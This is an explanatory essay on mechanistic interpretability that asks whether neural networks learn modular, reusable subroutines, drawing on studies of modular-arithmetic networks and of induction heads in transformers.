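# Evidence That Neural Networks Learn Modular, Interpretable Subroutines

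## What would count as a modular, interpretable subroutine

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on many numbers, called weights. Training gradually adjusts the weights until the network does well on a set of examples. Developers design the training process but not the method the trained network uses to turn inputs into outputs, and they usually do not know what that method is. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to recover it by examining the network's weights and internal activity.

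Researchers do not yet know whether a trained network solves problems with separate parts that a person can describe or with a tangle of computation that differs from one input to the next. In ordinary software, a programmer writes a sorting routine once, and every part of the program that needs a sorted list calls it. A network might contain similar subroutines, meaning internal computations that each do one describable job and can serve more than one task. If a network used a single adder wherever addition came up, understanding that adder would explain many behaviours, whereas if the network used a hundred overlapping methods, a careful study of one prompt would reveal little about the next. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) traces this kind of research to the hypothesis that networks can handle unfamiliar inputs because they share computation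 between cases.

By contrast, *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) proposes that ordinary training tends to produce "fractured entangled" representations. A representation is fractured when the network has several disconnected mechanisms for one concept, such as separate ways of doing the same arithmetic in different contexts, and entangled when mechanisms that ought to be independent interfere with each other. The paper compares this to spaghetti code, where logic is copied and pasted instead of being defined once in a function. It studies very small networks that each draw a single picture. Two of them drew the same skull, one after standard training and the other after an open-ended evolutionary search, but the evolved network was far more orderly inside. Networks that behave identically can therefore be organised differently, and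 only examining their internals can reveal the difference. The experiment cannot confirm whether large language models resemble the disorderly network, so that remains a guess.

### How a transformer works

Most of the evidence concerns transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. This gives each position in the text its own vector. Each layer of the network computes something from these vectors and adds the result back to them. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. The stream is a communication channel through which any later part of the network can read what any earlier part wrote, and it does no processing itself.

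Each layer has two sorts of part that write to the stream. Attention heads move information from earlier positions in the text to later ones. For a given position $i$, a head assigns a score $A_{ij}$ to position $i$ itself and to each earlier position $j$, and the scores add up to one. It multiplies the vector $x_j$ at each position by a matrix $W_V$, averages the results according to the scores, multiplies the average by a second matrix $W_O$, and adds the outcome to the stream at position $i$:

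$$h(x)_i = W_O \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_V\, x_j$$

The scores determine where the head gets information, and the two matrices determine what information it moves and in what form. Researchers can study the scores and the matrices separately, which is one reason attention heads were the first parts of language models they analyzed successfully.

A multilayer perceptron (MLP) block works on one position at a time. It typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream, passes it through a simple nonlinear function, multiplies its own fixed vector by the result, and adds the product to the stream. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the higher the probability the model assigns to it as the next token.

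A transformer's components are its attention heads and whole MLP blocks. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) examines five models that each have between 234 and 1,188 components but more than 200,000 neurons, so a researcher who studies neurons can describe a model in much finer detail than one who studies components.

### Features, superposition and circuits

A network's components and neurons are set by its design, and they may not match the steps of the method it has learned. Sharkey and colleagues argue that they often do not. Researchers therefore also look for features, which are directions or learned units in the network's activity that stand for something a person can name. A direction is a mixture of neurons or dimensions, and the further the activity extends along it, the more strongly the feature is present. In word vectors, for example, taking the vector for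 "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen", as if one direction stood for gender and another for royalty.

A stricter definition has proved hard to find. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) considered three working definitions without committing to any. More than two years later, Sharkey and colleagues still found no satisfying formal definition.

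"Toy Models of Superposition" (2022) shows why features don't always correspond to single neurons. It describes tiny networks trained to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When all five features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was rarely active, the network stored more than two, even though two dimensions have room for only two directions at right angles to each other. It could, for example, represent two features as opposite directions on one line. Storing more features than a network has neurons or dimensions, so that features share them, is called superposition. It causes interference, because activity in one feature looks like faint activity in others, but this does little harm if the features seldom occur together. These were toy networks trained on artificial data, and the paper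 leaves open how much of this carries over to real networks.

If real networks do the same, a single neuron will often respond to several unrelated things. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes one in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Because of superposition, two tasks can also depend on the same neuron or attention head while using different features inside it, so a high count of shared parts does not prove that the tasks use the same method.

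A circuit is a small subset of a network's parts and connections that is causally responsible for a behaviour. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) make this definition precise by representing the model as a graph, with attention heads and MLP blocks as nodes and the routes between them through the residual stream as edges. A circuit is a subgraph that connects input to output, and its complement contains all the other edges. The circuit hypothesis, as they define it, is that language models carry out their abilities through small subgraphs like these. A circuit is defined by the behaviour it produces, whereas a subroutine does a job that several behaviours may need, so a circuit could contain several subroutines and share some of them with other circuits.

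### Ablation and activation patching

An invented example shows how researchers find such parts. Suppose a small model completes "Ana grew up in Peru, so she speaks" with "Spanish", and the same sentence about Japan with "Japanese". Attention head A copies the country to the last position. MLP block B, in a later layer, converts the country into its language. Block M, in an early layer, does the same routine processing on every text, and no later component works properly without it. At the start, the researcher doesn't know what any of these components do.

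The simplest experiment is ablation, which means switching a part off, by setting it to zero or to its average, to see what breaks. If the researcher ablates head A on the Peru prompt, "Spanish" is no longer the model's top answer, and the model makes some common guess instead, such as "English". Ablating block B has a similar effect. Ablating block M also spoils the answer, but it damages nearly everything else the model can do as well. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that this difficulty arises because a model's activity on a prompt carries many facts at once (the text is in English, it concerns a person, the country is Peru), and ablation can disturb any of them.

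Activation patching isolates one fact. It replaces a part's activity on one input with its activity on another, to measure what that part contributes. *PatchLens* (2026), a guide to these methods for non-experts, describes it as a form of causal mediation analysis, in which an experimenter gives an intermediate variable the value it would have had under a different input. In the example, the procedure is:

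1. Choose two prompts that differ only in the fact of interest, such as the Peru and Japan sentences.
2. Run the model on the Peru prompt and save the activity of every component.
3. Run it on the Japan prompt without interference, to record its normal answer.
4. Run the Japan prompt again, but replace head A's output at the last position with the saved output from the Peru run.
5. Measure how far the answer has moved from "Japanese" towards "Spanish", and repeat the patch with other components.

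Suppose the logit for "Spanish" minus the logit for "Japanese" is +4 on the Peru prompt and −4 on the Japan prompt. If patching head A raises the Japan run to +2, it closes six points of the eight-point gap, so head A evidently carries most of the information about the country. Patching block M has no effect because its activity is the same in both runs, and patching only tests the effect of differences between the two prompts.

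The direction of the patch also matters. Copying activity from the Peru run into the Japan run tests whether a part is sufficient to restore "Spanish", while copying from Japan into Peru tests whether the part is necessary to keep it. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two tests are not symmetric. Patching only block B's output would restore "Spanish" completely, even though head A belongs to the circuit, because B's saved activity already includes A's effect. And if the model had a spare head that copied the country just as A does, disabling either head by itself would change little, so a test of necessity might miss both. Such backups exist in real models, and Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which they made up for about 70% of the lost contribution.

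A whole circuit is also called necessary if removing it breaks the behaviour, and sufficient if it reproduces the behaviour alone. To test whether A and B are sufficient, the researcher could run the Peru prompt while giving every other component its activity from the Japan run. The pair would pass, because the model would still answer "Spanish". If the researcher instead set every other component to zero, the pair would fail, because this would also disable block M. The choice of replacement activity can therefore affect whether components needed for every text count as part of a circuit.

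Circuits found in trained networks rarely pass the strictest versions of these tests. Shi and colleagues tested whether a circuit and the full model are equally likely to outscore each other on an example, whether removing the circuit leaves any trace of the full model's performance, and whether every edge in the circuit makes a difference. Two circuits programmers built into a network by hand met all three standards. Of four circuits researchers found in trained transformers, one met two standards, one met one and two met none, though all four were still far from random selections of parts.

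### Four properties that "modular" runs together

*Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2021) argues that modularity, like beauty in art, is something everyone agrees is important but nobody can define exactly. The paper distinguishes structural modularity, in which the wiring falls into distinct groups, from functional modularity, in which the groups do independent jobs. In its experiments, only extreme structural modularity produced functional modularity, so a network's wiring is a poor guide to how it divides its work.

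For trained language models, the functional side can usefully be divided into four properties. A part is localised if it makes up a small share of the network. It is specific to a job if removing it harms that job more than others. It is reused if it contributes to more than one task. It is describable if a person can state what it computes accurately enough to predict what it will do on new inputs. A part can have one of these properties and lack the rest. A few neurons might be essential to a task even though no one can say what they compute, and a store for one memorised fact could be localised, specific and easy to describe but play no role in any other task.

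Specificity and reuse are the easiest to confuse. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) ask separately whether a network uses different modules for different functions and whether it uses the same module each time it performs the same function. A network that learned two separate adders, one for each pair of numbers it received, would pass the test for specificity but fail the one for reuse. Of Kumar and colleagues' two complaints, fracture is a lack of reuse and entanglement is a lack of specificity.

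Unlike the two adders, block M is reused in every task and specific to none. Li and Subramani point out that a component critical for every task reveals little about how the model performs any one of them. They therefore measure specificity, along with necessity, sufficiency and consistency (how much the same parts recur across examples of one task).

Disabling a part to see what fails can mislead an experimenter about what the part does, even in ordinary hardware. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, researchers disabled a chip's transistors one at a time and checked whether it could still start each of several video games. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped every game, and disabling any one of another 1,565 stopped none. A few others stopped only one game, but the researchers reject the idea that any of these is a "Donkey Kong transistor", because the transistors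 carry out simple functions, such as adding binary digits, that aren't specific to any game. So a part that only one task seems to need may still have a general function, and an experimenter who tests only a handful of tasks could easily mislabel it.

A subroutine can be specific to one job and still be reused across many tasks. An adder, for example, should be specific to addition but used in every task that involves it, whether the text concerns invoices or dates. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) report neurons that are shared by several tasks in one domain and largely unnecessary for other domains. Good evidence for a subroutine would therefore be a part whose removal damages all the tasks that need its job and no others, together with a description of that job that stays accurate on new inputs.

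### The three claims of "Zoom In"

Much of this vocabulary and the optimism behind it goes back to *Zoom In*, an essay that Olah and colleagues at OpenAI published in March 2020 after spending thousands of hours studying the neurons of InceptionV1. They claimed that features are the fundamental units of neural networks and correspond to directions, that weights connect these features into circuits researchers can study rigorously, and that similar features and circuits form across different models and tasks, which they called universality.

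Their best-developed case was a family of neurons that detect curves, each at a different angle. The neurons fired for curves in both artificial images and photographs, and the weights feeding into each neuron formed the shape of the curve it detected. The researchers also set weights by hand according to their own account of the algorithm, and the resulting detectors behaved much like the originals, which is strong evidence that the part can be described. Later neurons for circles, spirals and three-dimensional shapes all reuse the curve detectors.

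One neuron in a middle layer of InceptionV1 detects cars by combining wheels at the bottom of a region with windows at the top. This circuit is very readable, but the next layer spreads the car feature over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues interpreted this as superposition. Other researchers have since disputed how readable InceptionV1's neurons are in general.

Olah and colleagues called their claims speculative and modelled them on three claims about cells that the biologist Theodor Schwann made in 1839, two of which survive in modern biology and one of which turned out to be badly wrong. Universality had the least support. Their evidence for it, which they described as anecdotal, was that curve detectors and detectors for the boundary between fine and coarse texture had appeared in four image networks. They suspected that universality was true, but they could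 not tell whether the few simple visual features they had compared were typical. Universality also differs from reuse. Two networks could each learn a curve detector without either of them using it for more than one purpose, and a network could reuse a part that no other network has.

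## Small networks trained on modular arithmetic

Universality is easiest to test on a task that researchers understand completely, with networks small enough to analyze in full. Modular addition has become the standard choice. To add two numbers modulo 113, divide their sum by 113 and keep the remainder, so 100 + 20 gives 7. Hours on a clock work the same way modulo 12, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. There are only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible input pairs, so a researcher can check a network on every one, which nobody can do with a language model.

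In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers, a and b, modulo 113. It had four attention heads, 512 neurons in its MLP block and a residual stream of 128 dimensions. The input was three tokens, a, b and an equals sign, and at the equals sign the network produced a logit for each possible answer from 0 to 112. The numbers were given as arbitrary labels, so the input did not show that 8 comes after 7. The researchers trained the network on 30% of the pairs and kept the rest for testing.

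The network soon got every training pair right while still failing on most of the others, which suggests it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training data (epochs), its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. Power and colleagues, who first reported such delayed generalisation in 2022, called it grokking. The network could not have memorised answers for pairs it never saw, so it must have learned a method for working them out.

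### Addition as rotation

The method places the numbers around a circle. For a chosen frequency k, the number a sits at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113. Adding 113 to a number moves it through k complete turns and back to the same place, so adding angles automatically gives addition modulo 113. The network does this in four steps:

1. The embedding, which looks up a vector for each token, turns a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b into cos(wb) and sin(wb).
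2. The attention heads and the MLP block combine these into the cosine and sine of w(a+b).
3. For each candidate answer c, the output weights compute cos(w(a+b−c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct answer.
4. The output weights add up the results from several frequencies.

Steps 2 and 3 use identities from school trigonometry:

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

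$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb)$$

$$\cos(w(a+b-c)) = \cos(w(a+b))\cos(wc) + \sin(w(a+b))\sin(wc)$$

The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely used five key frequencies, k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. To compute 100 + 20 at k = 14, the number 100 is at about 140° on the circle, with cosine −0.77 and sine 0.64, and 20 is at about 172°, with cosine −0.99 and sine 0.14. The first identity gives (−0.77)(−0.99) − (0.64)(0.14) = 0.67, and the second gives (0.64)(−0.99) + (−0.77)(0.14) = −0.74. These are the cosine and sine of 312°, the angle of 7 on this circle.

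One frequency is not enough because some wrong answers lie very close to the right one. At k = 14, for example, 15 is only about 3° from 7. The table shows cos(w(a+b−c)) for the correct answer and two wrong ones, with each frequency weighted equally for simplicity.

| Frequency k | c = 7 (correct) | c = 8 | c = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.998 |
| 35 | 1.00 | −0.37 | −0.99 |
| 41 | 1.00 | −0.65 | 0.82 |
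| 42 | 1.00 | −0.69 | 0.99 |
| 52 | 1.00 | −0.97 | −0.42 |
| Total | 5.00 | −1.97 | 1.40 |

All five waves peak together at the correct answer, while at other answers they partly cancel.

### Evidence from weights, activity and ablations

Nanda and colleagues found the algorithm with a Fourier transform, which rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves and shows how strong each wave is. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies had appreciable strength in the embedding, and later parts of the network made significant use of five of them. The weights from the neurons to the logits were almost entirely made up of ten waves, a cosine and a sine for each of those five frequencies. The remainder was less than 0.55% of the size of the whole.

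The network's activity on actual inputs matched too. When the researchers read the neurons' activity along each of the ten directions, the result was close to a multiple of cos(w(a+b)) or sin(w(a+b)), which explained 93% to 98% of the variation. A single frequency accounted for more than 85% of the variation in 433 of the 512 neurons. These neurons form separate groups, one per frequency. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) notes that earlier studies of modular addition all reported such disjoint circuits.

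These patterns might be by-products of some other method, so the researchers also ran ablations. Removing any one of the key frequencies from the logits sharply increased the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. Removing everything except the key frequencies lowered the loss by 70%, apparently because the rest was noise. Keeping only the neurons' activity along the ten directions halved the loss, while keeping only the activity outside them made the network do worse than random guessing. The ten directions are therefore necessary and sufficient, a much cleaner result than Shi and colleagues obtained for circuits in larger transformers.

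### Three phases of training

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the final algorithm, they could look for traces of it earlier in training. They tracked how well the network did with only the key frequencies, and how well it did on the training pairs with those frequencies removed.

In the first phase, memorisation, which lasted until about epoch 1,400, the network learned the training pairs without using the key frequencies. In the second, circuit formation, it relied increasingly on those frequencies, but its performance on unseen pairs barely changed. In the third, cleanup, from about epoch 9,400 to 14,000, the network lost its memorised answers and its error on unseen pairs suddenly fell.

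The researchers attribute this sequence to weight decay, a penalty on large weights. The rotation method needs smaller weights than memorisation does, so the penalty gradually pushes the network towards it. Networks trained without weight decay or a similar pressure did not grok, and networks given enough training pairs generalised without the delay. The circuit was largely in place before accuracy on unseen pairs jumped, so a network's performance can improve suddenly without an equally sudden change inside it.

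### The clock and the pizza

*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same products of sines and cosines in an image generator trained to draw the answer from pictures of the two numbers. The key frequencies vary from one training run to the next, which is a modest difference, like two programs using different constants. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) traces the choice of frequencies to the random weights a network starts with.

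In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add modulo 59. With ordinary attention, a one-layer network learned the rotation method, which they named the clock. When they fixed the attention scores so that every position counted equally, the network learned a different method, which they named the pizza.

A pizza network averages the points for a and b instead of adding their angles. The midpoint lies inside the circle, on the line that runs halfway between the two directions, and the MLP block doubles its angle to get the direction of a + b. The logit for a candidate answer c is then

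$$|\cos(w(a-b)/2)|\,\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

The extra factor at the front is the midpoint's distance from the centre, so when the midpoint at some frequency is very close to the centre, the network gets almost no signal at that frequency. For example, 100 + 20 and 62 + 58 both equal 7 modulo 113. At k = 14, the factor is 0.96 for the first pair but only 0.01 for the second, because 62 and 58 sit almost opposite each other on the circle. At k = 35, the factor for 62 and 58 is 0.73, so a network with several frequencies can still find the answer.

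Zhong and colleagues also used this weakness to tell the two methods apart. In the network with fixed attention, the logit for the correct answer depended strongly on a − b, as the pizza formula predicts. After they reduced the embedding to a single circle, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the logits and the clock formula about 75%. The network got 32.8% of all pairs right with one circle and 91.4% with three, so the circles compensate for each other's errors.

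A network's architecture influences whether it learns the clock or the pizza algorithm. The clock algorithm multiplies a quantity derived from a by one derived from b, which attention can do because its scores multiply the vectors it moves. The pizza algorithm only needs absolute values, which ordinary neurons can easily compute. When Zhong and colleagues gradually varied the strength of attention, networks switched between the algorithms at a fairly sharp point, and wider networks needed stronger attention to learn the clock. Some networks may have mixed the two.

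Many networks fitted neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that reached perfect accuracy had embeddings that passed Zhong and colleagues' strict test for circles. For networks with two to four layers, the figure was between 6% and 12%. The other embeddings included lines and three-dimensional curves, which the researchers left for later work.

Even the well-studied networks had a gap in their explanation. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, point out that earlier researchers had described what goes into the MLP block and what comes out, but not how the neurons turn one into the other. They answered this for pizza networks. Each neuron applies a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero, to a wave with its own offset φ. Adding up the neurons' contributions approximates the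 area under a curve:

$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left[\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w}{2}(a+b)+\varphi\right)\right]\cos(wc+2\varphi)\,d\varphi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

Each neuron supplies one thin rectangle of that area. The offsets in a trained network were spread roughly evenly around the circle, as this method requires, and the pattern held in another 150 transformers. The description only makes sense for the whole group of neurons that share a frequency, since no single neuron performs a recognisable step in addition.

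### Two explanations of the same network

Modular addition belongs to a large family of tasks that involve combining two elements of a group. A group is a set whose elements can be combined in pairs according to certain rules. The numbers modulo 113 form a group under addition. The 120 ways to rearrange five objects also form a group, where combining two rearrangements means doing one after the other, and the order matters, unlike in addition.

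Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that networks learn the same algorithm for every group. It uses representations, which assign a matrix to each element so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining the two elements. On this account, the network looks up the matrices for a and b, multiplies them, and scores each candidate c, with the correct result scoring highest. For modular addition the matrices are rotations, so the clock is a special case.

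Chughtai and colleagues tested this on seven groups. In their main network, trained on rearrangements of five objects, the scores from two representations explained 84.8% of the variation in the logits, and removing those scores destroyed the network's performance. However, networks that differed only in their random starting weights learned different representations, in different numbers and sometimes in a different order. The researchers concluded that universality holds in a weak form, where networks share general principles, but not in a strong form, where they share features and circuits.

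In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with the same kind of network and reached a different conclusion. They found no sign that the networks multiplied matrices, except in the trivial case where the matrix is a single number, +1 or −1. Instead, almost every neuron responded to cosets, which are equal-sized blocks that together make up a group. For example, the 120 rearrangements of five objects fall into five blocks of 24 according to which object comes first.

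A typical neuron receives one number that depends only on the block containing the first rearrangement and another that depends only on the block containing the second. The two numbers cancel if and only if the combined rearrangement puts a particular object in a particular place, so a neuron that fires rules out that placement. With five objects and five places, there are 25 such checks, which together identify the answer.

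Stander and colleagues argue that most of the earlier evidence fits their account as well as it fits the matrix account, because scores from counting shared blocks correlate with scores from matrices. They therefore looked for interventions whose results they could predict from their account. Across 128 networks, reversing the sign of both inputs to the neurons left accuracy at 100%, while reversing only one reduced it to zero. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value, which should make the cancellation easier to detect, lowered the loss, and there is no reason to expect that improvement under the matrix account.

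In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) concluded that both teams' explanations were incomplete. The matrices that Chughtai and colleagues noticed do appear, but they act by shuffling a small, fixed set of vectors, which also connects them to the blocks. To check their own explanation, Wu and colleagues turned it into a program that guarantees a minimum accuracy for a network without trying every input. The program guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for only 45% of the networks trained on rearrangements of five objects, but the two older explanations gave no useful guarantee.

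This dispute is a reason for caution in interpreting language models. The two teams disagreed about what the network computes, even though both ran ablations and could examine every weight and every possible input.

### One algorithm behind the variants

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) proposes that clocks, pizzas and the methods learned by simpler networks without attention are all versions of one algorithm. It resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which shows how to identify a number from its remainders. For example, if a number between 0 and 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Each remainder limits the answer to a set of candidates, and 10 is the only number in both sets.

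Since 113 is prime, it cannot be split up like this. McCracken and colleagues suggest that networks instead use approximate blocks of numbers that sit close together on the circle for one frequency. At k = 14, neighbours on the circle differ by 8, so a neuron that responds strongly to the answer 7 also responds to 15 and 112. A neuron with another frequency responds to a different set of neighbours, and the answer is the number in all the sets. The researchers prove that the number of frequencies needed for a clear answer grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and the counts in their trained networks followed that curve closely.

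They tested the idea on networks with one to four layers, including transformers of the design Zhong and colleagues had used. In the first layer, simple waves described nearly all the neurons well, and in many of the networks, replacing the neurons with those waves did not reduce accuracy. Describing the transformers' later layers required a more complicated formula. When the modulus was 66, which is not prime, networks tended to learn frequencies that produced exact blocks.

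The proposal unifies the earlier findings, but partly by describing networks less precisely. It does not specify which frequencies a network uses or whether its attention heads multiply or average, and a researcher would need to know both to edit or disable the circuit. It also links the results on addition to the cosets described by Stander and colleagues, but McCracken and colleagues have not tested the many groups between these two cases.

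### Multiplication in the wrong order

In *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024) applied the usual Fourier transform to networks that had learned to multiply modulo 97. They found that these networks used every frequency about equally, whereas the addition networks had been interpretable because they used only a few. For a while, multiplication therefore looked like a counterexample.

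*The Discrete-Log Clock* (Nguyen, 2026) shows that this apparent disorder comes from listing the numbers in the wrong order. The powers of 3 modulo 113 (1, 3, 9, 27, 81, 17, and so on) include every number from 1 to 112 before they repeat. Each of these numbers can therefore be written as 3 raised to some exponent, called its discrete logarithm, and multiplying two numbers means adding their exponents. For example, 9 is 3² and 27 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 17 modulo 113. A network could multiply by looking up the exponents and adding them on a circle, just as a clock network adds ordinary numbers.

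Nguyen trained a transformer with the same design and settings as the one used by Nanda and colleagues. Nguyen then analysed the same trained weights twice, changing only the order of the numbers. With the numbers in ordinary order, no frequency stood out and none of the 512 neurons was tuned to a single frequency. With the numbers ordered by their exponents, four frequencies stood out and 496 neurons were each tuned to a single frequency. The concentration of the embedding's energy, scored from 0 (spread evenly) to 1 (fully concentrated), rose from 0.07 to 0.58.

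The reordering comes from the mathematics of the task and was not adjusted to fit the network, so the analysis is unlikely to have created this pattern. Nguyen found the same mechanism for ten prime moduli and in about 80% of training runs modulo 113. However, the evidence is all descriptive. The paper reports no ablations, and Stander and colleagues had already shown that two accounts can fit the same description.

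The result also affects how to read negative findings elsewhere. Network activity that looks dense or tangled in the coordinates researchers chose might look simpler in others. Mathematicians knew the right coordinates for multiplication long before anyone trained a network on it, but nobody knows the right coordinates for most of what a language model does.

### A network with only one job

These studies provide strong evidence for only one of the four properties that a subroutine might have. The networks' parts can be described, in some cases well enough to replace neurons with formulas. The parts are hardly localised, since at least 433 of the 512 neurons in the main addition network take part. Specificity and reuse cannot be tested in a network that has only one task. Large language models such as Llama 3.1 8B also use periodic features for numbers, but the same network has to perform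 many other tasks as well. Nanda and colleagues note that larger models contain more circuits, which perform harder tasks, and that their own analysis took a lot of manual work.

A few experiments have introduced a second task. Furuta and colleagues took a network that had grokked one operation, froze everything except the layers that read the input and write the output, and trained those layers on another operation. Networks frozen after addition learned multiplication faster, and vice versa. Freezing the embeddings instead hindered learning. On Nguyen's account, both operations can use the same adder if each has its own way of looking up numbers, which may explain these results. But a network frozen after subtraction did not even help with relearning subtraction, so the test is hard to interpret. Freezing the weights also forced the network to reuse them, so the experiment cannot show that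 ordinary training would lead to reuse.

When Furuta and colleagues trained one network on addition, subtraction and multiplication together, it learned all three but needed more than the 30% of pairs that was enough for each operation alone. *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (2026) also trained networks on two or three operations at once and found that they consistently mastered multiplication before addition. The paper interprets its results as several solutions superposed in a compact region of the space of possible weights. Such an arrangement could contain one adder that serves both operations or two adders that happen to overlap. Telling these apart would require disabling the parts that one operation depends on and measuring the damage to the other.

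## Induction heads, observed as models train

Almost every kind of text that a language model predicts contains repetition, such as names in stories and function names in code. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage and colleagues found that some attention heads in small language models use this repetition to predict the next token. They called these induction heads.

### How two heads complete a pattern

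Suppose a text mentions "Mr Dursley" and later reaches "Mrs Durs". The model splits the surname into three tokens, "D", "urs" and "ley", so it has just read the second "urs" and should now predict "ley". The text has the form $[A][B]\ldots[A]$, where A is "urs" and B is "ley", and the right continuation is B. Two attention heads in different layers produce it:

1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head copies information about each token into the next position. The vector at the first "ley" now also records that "urs" came before it.
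2. In a later layer, an induction head at the second "urs" finds the position that follows an earlier "urs", which is the first "ley". It copies "ley" forward and so raises its logit.

A head scores an earlier position by comparing a query vector computed from the current position with a key vector computed from the earlier one. In the first layer, the key for "ley" contains nothing about the token before it, so the previous-token head has to add that information. All the heads in a layer read the residual stream before any of them writes to it, so the induction head has to be in a later layer than the previous-token head. An ordinary one-layer transformer therefore cannot have induction heads.

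The rule works whatever A and B are, so researchers test for it with random tokens, where memorised phrases are no help. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, repeat a random sequence of s tokens. They then average the attention that a head pays, from each token in the second copy, to the token that came next in the first:

$$\text{prefix-matching score} = \frac{1}{s-1}\sum_{i=1}^{s-1} A_{s+i,\,i+1}$$

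*Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports induction-head scores between 0.87 and 0.98 for eight small open models. A perfect induction head would score 1, and a random head scores about 0.01. These results cover more networks than the four in which Olah and colleagues had seen curve detectors.

Heads that behave alike can use different mechanisms, as with the clock and pizza algorithms. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes evidence of another mechanism in GPT-2. An earlier head records the position of the previous "urs", and the induction head uses that position to attend to the token that follows it.

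### A sudden change early in training

In-context learning is a model's ability to use information in its prompt without any change to its weights. Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic proposed that induction heads might provide most of this ability in models of every size. They measured it as the loss on the 50th token of a text minus the loss on the 500th. A positive difference means that the model predicts better when it has more text to draw on. This measure is broader than few-shot learning, which many researchers use and which involves giving a model a few worked examples of a task.

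They studied 34 transformers and saved snapshots of each during training. The small ones had one to six layers, some with MLP blocks and others with only attention heads, and the largest had 40 layers and 13 billion parameters. In models with at least two layers, the difference jumped from under 0.15 to roughly 0.4 early in training, between about 2.5 billion and 5 billion tokens, and then stayed level. A difference of 0.4 means the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the later position. Induction heads formed in the same period, and the training loss had a visible bump. The researchers called this the phase change. One-layer models had no bump and little in-context learning.

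The models' predictions also changed as induction implies. In the first paragraph of a Harry Potter book, a model became much better at completing "The Dursleys", which occurs several times. It became worse at predicting "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

Olsson and colleagues offered six lines of evidence and rated each one themselves. The table gives their ratings for the claim that induction heads perform most in-context learning.

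| Line of evidence | Small, attention only | Small, with MLP blocks | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads and in-context learning appear together | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational |
| Changing the architecture shifts both | Medium, interventional | Medium, interventional | Weak, interventional |
| Removing induction heads reduces in-context learning | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | No test |
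| Some induction heads also perform abstract tasks | – | – | Plausibility |
| The known mechanism should help in-context learning | Weak, mechanistic | – | – |
| Large models resemble small ones during training | – | – | Analogy |

Only the change of architecture and the ablations intervene on the models. In the architectural experiment, each head could blend the key at position j with the key from the position before:

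$$k_j^{\text{new}} = \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}$$

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" modified the transformer so that each attention head's key at a given position mixes the keys of the current and preceding tokens. The mix is weighted by σ(α), a value between 0 and 1, where α is learned in training. This lets a head match on the preceding token without help from another layer. One-layer models with this change developed in-context learning, and two-layer models developed it earlier in training than unmodified ones.

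The ablations are the strongest evidence in "In-context Learning and Induction Heads". The paper reports more than 50,000 of them and finds that nearly all the in-context learning in small attention-only models came from induction heads. It includes no ablations for its large models, partly because the compute required grows faster than model size.

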